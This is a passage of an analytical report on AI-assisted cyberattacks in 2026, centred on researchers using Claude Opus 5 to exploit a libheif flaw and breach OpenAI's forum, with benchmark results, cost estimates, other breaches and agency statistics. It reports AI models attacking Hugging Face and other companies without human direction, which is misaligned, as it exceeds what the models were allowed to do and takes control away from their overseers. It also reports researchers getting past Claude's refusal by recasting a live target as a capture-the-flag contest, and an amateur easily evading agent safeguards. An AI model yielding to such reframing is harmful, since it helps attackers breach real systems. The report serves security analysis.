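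During the rehearsal on the researchers' own forum, Opus 5 worked without supervision, according to Cornelißen. It first refused to write an exploit for a live site on someone else's servers. The researchers got around this by presenting the forum as a target in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition in which players break into systems built for the purpose. Blanco (2026), in *Falla libheif OpenAI*, considers this revealing about how much such limits hold anyone back.

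Blanco says Claude succeeded on the researchers' own equipment at 06:00 UTC on 25 July and on their hosted forum at 10:00. Those times can't be right, because the researchers rehearsed before attacking OpenAI's forum, which they had broken into by 06:00 UTC. The times fit if they are in Indian time, which is five and a half hours ahead of UTC. Claude would then have finished the rehearsal at about 04:30 UTC, and the researchers would have used its work on OpenAI within an hour and a half.

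Trent and Blanco both say that Claude did not find the login flaw, which turned control of a forum into access to OpenAI's code. The people therefore made that discovery, and Claude helped them test an idea they already had.

Cornelißen quotes the researchers as saying that "skilled human guidance remained important". This is more believable because Hacktron sells an AI product and might have been tempted to give the AI more of the credit. But it also sells its experts' services, so it has some reason to say they are still needed.

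### What changed when Opus 5 came out

Collins (2026) writes in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* that the release of Opus 5 "changed everything". Opus 4.8 had failed over several sessions to get past ASLR, but Opus 5 got past it within about three hours.

The researchers got their exploit from Opus 5, a model that Anthropic considered relatively weak at exploitation. In the launch announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but that the model had improved at them anyway because it was more capable in general. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for security work, at finding vulnerabilities but was "substantially behind" at exploiting them.

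The switch from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the nearest thing to an experiment in the episode. The people, the flaw and the forum software stayed the same, and the two attempts were only about a day apart, so Opus 5 was probably better at the task. But the researchers had watched Opus 4.8 get stuck and may have described the problem better the second time. Luck also matters, because these models can fail at a task several times and then succeed. And the comparison doesn't show how the researchers would have done without either model.

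An earlier project by the same firm gives some idea of how much human help these models used to need. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), published in April, describes how Pedhapati asked an older Claude Opus to attack an outdated copy of the Chrome browser inside the chat program Discord. The model succeeded after a week of back and forth, and he spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. In July, Opus 5 needed one night and part of a morning. The targets were different, and a Chrome exploit may be harder to write, but both jobs involved an old copy of software with a flaw its developers had already dealt with, and the drop from a week to a night is large.

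### What the attack cost

*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the researchers spent under $3,000 on AI use to break into OpenAI. Trent gives the same figure for their entire investigation of libheif, which went on to cover Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and others. If Trent is right, the OpenAI part may have cost much less than $3,000.

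This is only the bill for the models and does not include the researchers' time. AI companies charge by the token, which here means a fragment of text, not a login token.

In the April experiment, Pedhapati paid $2,283 in model fees, but Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* puts the full cost at about $6,283. The $4,000 difference works out to $200 for each of his 20 hours. If the three researchers each spent only 20 hours on OpenAI in July, their time at that rate would be worth $12,000, at least four times their model bill. They could easily have spent more hours than that.

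The $3,000 also leaves out the months of earlier research, some of which presumably led nowhere. A firm estimating the cost of breaking into a company like OpenAI would have to include that failed work.

According to Kanchwala, the Journal reported that the operation took a fraction of the time and money it would traditionally have required. That is very plausible for the exploit, but nobody has published an estimate of what the whole operation would traditionally have cost. Both this operation and a traditional one would have taken experienced people's time, whether or not they were paid.

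Cheap model use does matter to an attacker who already has the skills. OpenAI's $6,500 would have covered the fees more than twice, and a criminal could expect to sell access to OpenAI's code for far more. At these prices, the cost of AI would hardly limit how many targets such an attacker could try.

### Why one break-in can't measure what AI added

How much Claude added depends on what Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini would have done without it. They might have written the exploit themselves in two weeks, given up on libheif and found another way into a site with OpenAI's login, or decided that the idea wasn't worth the trouble. Claude's contribution could therefore be anything from saving them some time to being the reason the attack happened.

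The case also became public because the attempt succeeded. Other teams may have given the same models similar tasks in July and got nothing, and they would have had little reason to write about it. One success shows that the models can do this kind of task, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed.

Hacktron later repeated the exercise. According to *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron's site for its wider investigation of libheif, AI cut the time from first probing a target to running commands on it to between one and three days. This makes it less likely that the OpenAI exploit was a fluke. But the site doesn't give the original time, and the same experts were doing the work. The site also credits GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, alongside Opus 5 and Hacktron's software for directing them, so Claude may have been less special than the headlines implied.

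### Tests of exploiting known flaws

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they give every model the same fixed set of tasks and count failures as well as successes. Most cybersecurity benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and exploitation is also where Claude contributed most to Hacktron's work.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into a single index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, was mainly about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April and given to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI compared it with the trend in earlier models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, reaching in April a level that the trend predicted for November. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a real jump. OpenAI's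 GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

ExploitGym, one of the tests in the index, shows how far this is from reliable hacking. It has 898 real vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and ordinary programs. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to exploit that flaw to run its own commands. The percentages below are calculated from the results Willison quotes.

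| Model | Flaws exploited, out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% |
| Each of the others | Under 15 | Under 2% |

These shares somewhat understate the models' ability, because many of the flaws can't give an attacker that much control. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws can. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws it could have. The best model still failed most of the time, but GPT-5.5 succeeded more than twice as often as the model before it.

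ExploitGym turns off standard security protections, so success there resembles what Opus 4.8 achieved on 24 July with ASLR off. Hacktron had difficulty with the next step. ExploitBench is a closer match. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, leaves the protections on, and awards up to 16 points depending on how much control the model gains. Epoch AI lists ExploitBench among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most.

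These results fit what happened in July fairly well, although they didn't include Opus 5 or its exact task. In the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Anthropic's description of Opus 5 suggests that it falls between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. With models improving this fast, it isn't surprising that one model failed at an exploit and its successor succeeded.

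### Tests of finding flaws

It is much less clear that the newest models are better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found no flaw-finding benchmark that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so it looked at what happened when organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software.

Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may have come from more searching rather than better tools, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free model use to the organisations in its programme. Epoch AI could not separate the two effects.

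The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that older tools had already caught many of the flaws there were to find. Its maintainers had checked the code with several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. However, curl is an extreme case because few programs have had so much scrutiny, and a model can't find flaws that others have already removed.

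Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. This is partly because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

The July break-in followed the same pattern. An older model found the flaw in libheif without much difficulty, but the researchers had to wait for a newer one to exploit it. This is only one case, and the flaw was fairly easy to find, but it fits the test results, which also suggest that the ability to exploit flaws was scarcer in mid-2026 than the ability to find them.

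It also suggests why an AI could do this part of the job overnight. The model can try an exploit on the test machine, see whether it runs a command, and try again without asking anyone. Someone deciding whether OpenAI's forum is worth attacking can't check their answer as quickly.

### Tests of longer attacks

A break-in usually takes several steps. To test whether AI can carry out a series of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated networks and asks a model to start outside and gain full control. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports some improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on these longer simulations.

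The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A commenter in dgavey's discussion thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, put the cost of a full takeover with Mythos Preview at around $10,000. In another simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it, according to Epoch AI.

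The simulated networks had no one defending them. The same commenter, quoting the institute's paper, points out that the security software was not set to block anything and that a model lost no points for setting off alarms. A noisy intruder could therefore score as well as a careful one. Quinn, who covered the evaluation for the technology site Digit, writes that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

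This limitation may matter less than it seems. Cornelißen reports that only one company is known to have noticed anything during Hacktron's wider investigation, even though the team uploaded thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. Many real companies apparently don't monitor that part of their systems either.

The simulations also cover planning a route from one system to the next, which Claude did not do in July. A real incident that month is stronger evidence of AI's ability to do this than any simulation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without human direction, using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The paper argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect this ability. So the researchers' control over strategy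 in the forum attack shows how they chose to work, and we shouldn't take it as the limit of what AI could do at the time. However, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased and more capable than anything the public could use.

### Whether a less skilled attacker could have done it

Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan made the boldest version of this claim. He told TechCrunch, in a remark that Сизов relays, that anyone could use these tools to hack a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. He is probably right about the price, or close to it, but his claim that anyone could do it is harder to accept.

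The people who did it were specialists. Hacktron describes its team as top capture-the-flag players and experienced professional hackers. They suspected the login system because they understood how such systems go wrong, and looked at image decoding because they knew it is often weak. A beginner with the same subscription would have had to come up with these ideas, or get a model to suggest them and then recognise that they were good.

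Hacktron warns that such attacks are "not out-of-the-box exploits". The attacker has to identify the target's version of libheif and tailor the picture to it, and some of the team's later attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic says that its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways of running commands on other machines, went to bed, and woke up to a complete working exploit. Hacktron needed Claude for this same step. But engineers at an AI company aren't typical beginners, Anthropic doesn't say how many tried and got nothing, and Mythos Preview wasn't available to the public.

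Users outside Anthropic were more cautious. OODA Loop's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, from May, reports that people testing such models in real settings thought they might still need significant human expertise to use them well. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, about a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software, gives one reason. The models were very good at finding vulnerabilities but also produced many false alarms, so security engineers reviewed every finding before passing it on. A beginner would have trouble telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms, except where a working exploit proves the vulnerability is real.

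The tests above can't settle the question because they measure models working alone, not people working with models. Reports from companies that tried Mythos Preview are slightly better evidence. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These are impressions from experts using the model in their own companies, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. They show how useful AI is to a professional team, but not whether it can replace one.

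A better test would be to give copies of the same vulnerable forum to beginners and experts, let half of each group use an AI model, and record how many got in and how long they took. If beginners with AI did about as well as experts without it, Fredrikson's claim would look much stronger. If AI mostly made the experts faster, the July break-in would be a good example of its main effect.

The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that, by July 2026, a publicly available model could probably write memory exploits for people who know how websites and login systems fail but can't write such exploits themselves. This group is large compared with the few specialists who could write them before, which is worrying even if the claim doesn't extend to everyone who can afford a subscription.

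Sizov also quotes a social media comment asking what a government could do with these tools if three people could do this. The evidence fits that worry better than Fredrikson's. A government already has hackers with the skills that the researchers supplied in July, and it has many more of them.

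## Other break-ins of 2026 and the official counts

The intruders who broke into OpenAI's forum got in through software that OpenAI hadn't written, as attackers repeatedly did in other hacks of 2026. They differed from the other attackers in who they were, and they told OpenAI about the break-in a few hours later, which few of the others probably did.

Four other cases show the range of break-ins in 2026. In May, malicious code in a popular set of programming tools infected two OpenAI employees' computers. In June, researchers described an amateur who had used Claude and Codex to break into 14 companies. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and in October a startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems.

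| Case | Way in | Role of AI | What the intruders reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' computers (May) | Malicious versions of TanStack, a set of programming tools | None reported | Some internal code repositories, from which they stole credentials | OpenAI, within two days |
| 14 companies (reported in June) | Flaws in services that the companies had exposed to the internet | Did most of the technical work | Sensitive data | The owner of a server that the attacker was using as a base |
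| Hugging Face (July) | Several vulnerabilities, at least three of them previously unknown | Attacked without human direction | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later claimed responsibility |
| Anthropic (October) | Flaws in another company's business software | Found the way in | Some sales, human resources and IT systems | Anthropic's monitoring caught part of it before Cathedral reported it |

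### Getting in through someone else's software

TanStack is a set of free tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 11 May a group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack publishes its packages and released 84 malicious files across 42 of them. The wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day and infected developers' computers with a worm, a program that spreads by itself. This is known as a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software people already trust and waits for them to install it.

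Two of the infected computers belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, says that the intruders got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. They stole a limited amount of credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in. OpenAI found no sign that they had taken other code or customer data, or used what they stole.

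The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers use these certificates to check that a program really comes from OpenAI, so a thief who had one could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as real. OpenAI found no such fakes but replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

Outsiders had got into OpenAI's internal code more than ten weeks before Hacktron did. In both cases the intruders could open whatever an employee could. The May intruders did more damage, since they stole something and OpenAI had to replace every credential in the affected repositories.

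The forum was vulnerable because its copy of libheif was out of date, whereas the employees' computers were infected because they downloaded a package that was too new. After an earlier incident involving a code library called Axios, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that reject very recent packages, which gives other people time to notice problems with them. The two infected computers didn't have those settings yet.

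*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Cathedral's agents also got in through vulnerabilities in third-party business software. They found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said Cathedral had already spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had failed.

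The 12-hour figure therefore excludes the days of unsuccessful work. It is also a little unclear what the figure measures. Yildirim and Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, write that the agents *found paths* to the systems in that time. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, writes that they opened the transcripts and messages in that time, which would be a bigger achievement.

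Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking its testing programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

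Anthropic is probably right that this was a long way from stealing a model. Cathedral, which Tangermann says investors have valued at $1.4 billion, benefits if people think the danger is large, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic, according to Yildirim. But the same breach might not count as limited at most companies. They have no model weights to protect, and their sales records, salaries and internal messages are a large part of what a thief would want.

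The Post quoted Cathedral's report as saying that weaknesses in ordinary business software "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". Fortune had made a similar point about OpenAI a month earlier, and both break-ins support it. Cathedral turned to a supplier's software after failing against Anthropic's, much as Hacktron had avoided Discourse's own code. When a company protects its own code well, an attacker has good reason to look at everything else it uses, and even companies that build no AI use plenty of outside software.

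### How little an attacker needed to know

The June case supports Matt Fredrikson's claim, that anyone could now hack a company like OpenAI, better than the forum break-in did.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who had taken over a server and was using it to attack other targets. The server's owner, a friend of the research group, downloaded the attacker's working files before cleaning up the machine and noticed that the attacker had been using Claude. OALABS then analysed more than 1,000 sessions with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

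Investigators had the attacker's instructions to the AI agents, so they had better evidence than usual of what he knew. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes OALABS as finding that he often typed only "vague, low-skill prompts" and let Claude work out the rest. Claude researched which services a target had exposed, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code and checked that it worked. The attacker also got past most of the agents' safeguards easily.

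The amateur left much more to the agents than Hacktron's researchers did, and still got into 14 companies. This is direct evidence that by mid-2026 a person with little skill could break into real businesses with AI tools anyone could buy.

It doesn't show that he could have broken into OpenAI. Hacktron wanted one particular company, so it had to deal with whatever defences that company had. Someone who doesn't mind which company he robs can give up on a difficult target and try another. Part of OALABS's report covers exploits for "N-days", flaws that are already public, like the one in libheif. These exploits work best against companies that are slow to install fixes.

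Fredrikson should therefore claim only that an amateur with AI can hack *some* companies, and can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. This threatens a business with ordinary defences more directly than anything Hacktron did, because such a business is more likely to attract someone working down a list than a specialist team with months to spend.

The amateur left his files on someone else's machine, and they revealed his identity and his location in Addis Ababa, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. He had asked the agents for help mainly with stealing data, which takes different skills from getting away with it, though an agent could presumably have advised him on that too.

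### Attacks that no person ordered

Unlike in the other break-ins, no person chose the target of the Hugging Face attack, but it was not the only case of its kind. Fortune's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reported on 31 July that Claude had hacked three companies during testing. Tangermann writes that several leading AI companies have admitted to such escapes during the year.

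Only a company that develops or tests such models can cause an accident like this, but any company can be harmed by one. Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder on its servers whether or not the attack was intended. These cases are weak evidence of how often or how well criminals use AI, because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that the public couldn't use. They are better evidence of what attackers may be able to buy later.

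### Who noticed

Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the startup's access the same day. It also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws. This is a better result than at OpenAI in July, where nobody shut the researchers out in time. But Anthropic claims to have noticed only some of the activity, and it accuses Cathedral of not disclosing the full extent, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring missed part of it.

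OpenAI identified the TanStack infection within two days of the malicious packages' release. Warnings from others may have helped, since an attack on more than 170 packages attracts attention and the first company to notice it can alert the rest. A company that is the only target gets no such warning.

Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI claimed responsibility. In the amateur's case, he had run more than a thousand sessions before the owner of a server he was using as a base provided the evidence.

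A collection of published cases always makes detection look better than it is, because unnoticed break-ins never get published. These cases therefore don't show that victims usually find out.

### Why these cases became public

The reasons these cases became public affect what we can learn from them. OpenAI needed its Mac users to update their apps, so it could hardly have kept the May attack secret. The amateur's case came out because he was careless with his files. Hacktron and Cathedral both sell security services and gained from the publicity. The targets were also unusually interesting, and a story about Claude being used against OpenAI will spread further than one about a little-known company with an old web server.

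This probably exaggerates how often AI plays a large part in a break-in and how quickly it succeeds. Cathedral spent several days failing to get into Anthropic's own software, and this became public only because Anthropic mentioned it in its defence.

An attack that uses AI may also leave better evidence than one that doesn't. A hacker working without AI leaves traces of what he did but seldom a record of what he was thinking. The amateur's sessions contained his instructions and the agents' work. When researchers get hold of such files, they can describe the attack in unusual detail, and people are more likely to remember a detailed story.

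Selection also skews the list in the other direction, because it leaves out skilled criminals who cover their tracks and companies that found an intruder and kept quiet. AI could be helping both careless and careful attackers, but the public record mostly contains the careless ones.

One published case does include the number of attempts. Yildirim, citing Reuters, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents powered by DeepSeek and Claude Code to target more than 1,200 websites over several weeks. The hacker broke into more than 100 of them, or roughly one in twelve. How much data the hacker took is unclear.

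This kind of attacker can fail more than 90% of the time and still break into a hundred businesses. But one in twelve is not the chance that such an attack would succeed against an ordinary company's website. The rate for all companies would be lower if the hacker picked sites because they looked vulnerable. A more patient attacker, though, might do better if the agents spent only a few minutes on each site.

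The June case alone proves that low-skilled attackers can carry out such attacks. To find out how common these attacks have become, we need counts from organisations that hear about many incidents, including routine ones.

### What the agencies reported

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents to carry out an attack. Their developers meant them for security testing, in which a company pays someone to attack it and report what they find.

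Artex is the framework currently getting the most attention. It was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI models.

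Unlike Hacktron's specialists, the attackers who worried the NCSC in November relied on cheap, widely available, ready-made software and models. An AI company that blocks misuse of its own model can do little about an attacker who runs an open model.

Three weeks earlier, the evidence had been less clear. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, would warn of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented increase in incidents. The evidence was mainly a surge in the number of vulnerabilities that software companies were finding and fixing, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

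The two statements are compatible. Reports take time to arrive, so the agency may not have recognised a rise that began in September until later in the autumn. Attackers may also have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. In that case AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total rose much less. We can't tell from the phrase "a marked rise" how large the increase was, or from what level.

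Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. The daily rate had therefore risen roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 reports to about 52. AI is a suspected factor in many of these breaches, but the 830 reports are not a count of AI attacks.

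The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure (essential services such as power and water) around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Because a warning is meant to prompt action, it can be justified even if few attacks have succeeded. Being targeted is also much more common than being breached. Most of the 1,200 websites in the campaign that Reuters described were targeted but not breached.

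### Whether attacks really increased

The number of reports can rise without any increase in attacks. Companies may get better at detecting intruders, or a regulator may remind them of their duty to report. One break-in at a firm that handles data for hundreds of others can also lead each of them to file a separate report. Such a break-in could most easily distort the Japanese figure, which covers only 16 days.

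The label "AI-assisted" is also a problem because someone has to decide that AI was involved. After a summer of headlines about AI hacking, investigators were probably looking for it more carefully, so the same kind of attack that a company would have blamed on an unknown criminal in March could have been labeled AI-assisted by October.

However, better detection alone probably doesn't explain an eightfold increase between spring and autumn, since companies don't usually improve that much at noticing intruders in a few months. The timing also fits a real rise in attacks, since the British increase began in September, the Japanese reports are from October, and the FBI dates the campaigns it described to October at the latest. The NCSC also offers a plausible cause, cheap tools that attackers could pick up quickly.

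The agreement between the British and American agencies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two countries share intelligence and both agencies have pointed to Artex. Both countries also belong to the Five Eyes alliance, which warned in June that AI would transform cyberattacks within "months", and people who have made a prediction are inclined to notice evidence for it. The Japanese figure is more independent, because it comes from a privacy regulator that receives reports of breaches regardless of their cause.

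A real increase in break-ins in the autumn of 2026 seems very likely, but its size and AI's share of it are uncertain. Measurements that don't depend on victims' reports would help. Researchers run decoy servers solely to attract attackers, and if attacks on an unchanged set of decoys had also multiplied since the spring, better reporting couldn't be the reason. Insurance claims would also help, since a company is unlikely to claim for a break-in that cost it nothing.

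Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. These fixes protect anyone who installs them, but a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and it takes time to reach everyone who needs it. Hacktron got into OpenAI's forum during such a delay. With a thousand fixes a month, attackers have many more of these delays to exploit, and AI has made the exploits easier to write.

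### The NCSC's case against alarm

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the post that Martin reports on, the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency considers AI highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change what they want.

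According to the agency that sees the British incidents, a company worried about AI hackers would do better to finish its ordinary security work than to buy exotic new defences. This is a useful correction to some of the coverage, which might lead a company to assume that its existing defences are useless.

The NCSC also wrote that the frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability, yet it described an "uplift in capability" from using them. It seems to mean that the agents do familiar things more quickly and cheaply, search more thoroughly and learn from their failures at once. The claim is reasonable for a typical attacker, who already knows how to break into systems, but less true of the amateur in the OALABS case, for whom writing an exploit probably was a new capability. If many people like him take up hacking, the typical attacker will be less skilled.

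The NCSC's statement also covers only attacks it "has seen". The agency says the frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and warns that future versions may be quieter. It has therefore probably seen more noisy attacks than quiet ones, and noisy attackers are probably not the most skilled. The attacks it missed could be harder to prevent. The Hugging Face case shows that AI can find and use previously unknown flaws, and installing updates doesn't protect against those.

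Even so, most of the attacks described here were preventable. A setting OpenAI had already chosen would have stopped the May attack, and the amateur's N-day exploits targeted flaws that were already public. But OpenAI was still installing that protection, and the attack succeeded because two computers did not have it yet.

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC who co-wrote the post, has said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. The frameworks' thoroughness is part of the problem. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. A company that had protected nearly all its machines used to have decent odds against an intruder who checked a few of them, but its odds are worse when an intruder can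 check every machine with almost no effort.

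## Where else the same weaknesses exist and what would have stopped the attack

The attack on OpenAI required three conditions at once. A supplier's software contained an outdated component, OpenAI's login system trusted that supplier's site too much, and an employee had connected an AI account to internal code. A company that meets only the first condition could lose control of its forum, but the intruders would need another way into its code.

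Whether the OpenAI hack shows that every company is exposed therefore depends on how often these conditions occur, especially together. Outdated components are extremely common, but the other two conditions are harder to count.

### Where libheif turned up

After the forum break-in, Hacktron spent months looking for libheif in other products, in an investigation it calls HEIF Heist. The name covers attacks on several flaws in libheif and a related library, libde265, not only the flaw used in the break-in. rootxharsh and colleagues say they traced libheif through Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise, Ruby on Rails and three Node.js frameworks for building websites (Next.js, Astro and Gatsby). They think any application that accepts HEIC, HEIF or AVIF images from users is "highly likely" to be affected.

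That claim is too strong. A program that contains the library is open to attack only if it passes strangers' pictures to the library, the installed version has a usable flaw, and somebody writes an exploit that works on that particular set-up.

The same version of Next.js could be open to attack on a company's own server but safe when hosted by Vercel or Netlify. Rahal and Silbermann (2026), writing for the Next.js project, announced a critical flaw in how it processes AVIF images, which let people run commands on a server without logging in. The project moved up a planned security release because of it. Vercel (2026), the company behind Next.js, told its hosting customers that they didn't need to do anything. Netlify (2026), a competing host, said its customers' sites never run the affected code because Netlify processes their images with its own service.

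Other flaws in libheif are less serious. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, analysed one that could crash a program but found no evidence that it could give an attacker control.

The support for Hacktron's claims about named products is uneven.

| Product | What Hacktron says an attacker could do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | Run commands, with a forum account | Discourse's advisory and the break-in at OpenAI |
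| Next.js | Run commands, without an account | The project's own critical advisory |
| GitHub Enterprise | Run commands, with an account | A public record that describes a different kind of flaw |
| Slack | Run commands and leak files | A short video that Hacktron links to |
| Meta's main products | Run commands by uploading a picture | An advisory about libheif itself |

Hacktron links to a vulnerability record for GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, but the record doesn't mention pictures. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19118* (2026), an attacker needed permission to change a repository and had to time several uploads precisely. The researchers may have gotten a malicious picture to the decoder this way, or Hacktron may have linked to the wrong record. Either way, an attacker would need much more access than a stranger has on a public forum.

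Slack and Meta may well have had the problem. Companies that run their own services can fix a flaw without telling anyone, so the lack of public confirmation is weak evidence against Hacktron's claim. The researchers say only that they traced the library to Rails, Astro and Gatsby, not that they broke into them.

*WordPress libheif RCE* (Tiron, 2026), which came from outside Hacktron, demonstrates the same kind of attack against WordPress, the software behind many blogs and company websites. Some pixels in the picture that the website sends back reveal where things are in the server's memory. The exploit uses them to get past ASLR, the protection that held up Opus 4.8 in July. It works on specific combinations of software on Ubuntu and Debian, so an attacker would have to adapt it to most other sites.

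Fixing the forum's flaw was not enough to stop all of these attacks. Hacktron found other flaws in later versions of libheif and recommends version 1.23.2 or newer. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-84383* explains that sharp, an image-processing library for Node.js, comes with its own copy of libheif. Updating the operating system's copy could therefore leave sharp's copy unchanged. The page adds that the official version of Node.js lacks a build option that would make such an exploit significantly harder.

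A great deal of software evidently contains libheif, and at least some of it was open to attack in the summer of 2026. But far fewer products have developers who have confirmed that a picture could run commands.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Nearly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). On 21 October, PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. How widely software is used is not a good measure of danger, since by that measure PHP2Shell should have been a catastrophe.

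Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. Most large programs have a list of bugs that somebody once judged harmless, often on the now outdated assumption that an attack would take too much expert work.

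Sabin wrote that hackers could "easily exploit" the flaws, but also quoted researchers at the security firm Wiz, who described "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". The evidence fit Wiz's description better. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported a day after the fix that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

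*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the weakness on 17 October, four days before the fix. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) says that researchers identified the weakness before hackers could exploit it, which is true only if those early attempts failed.

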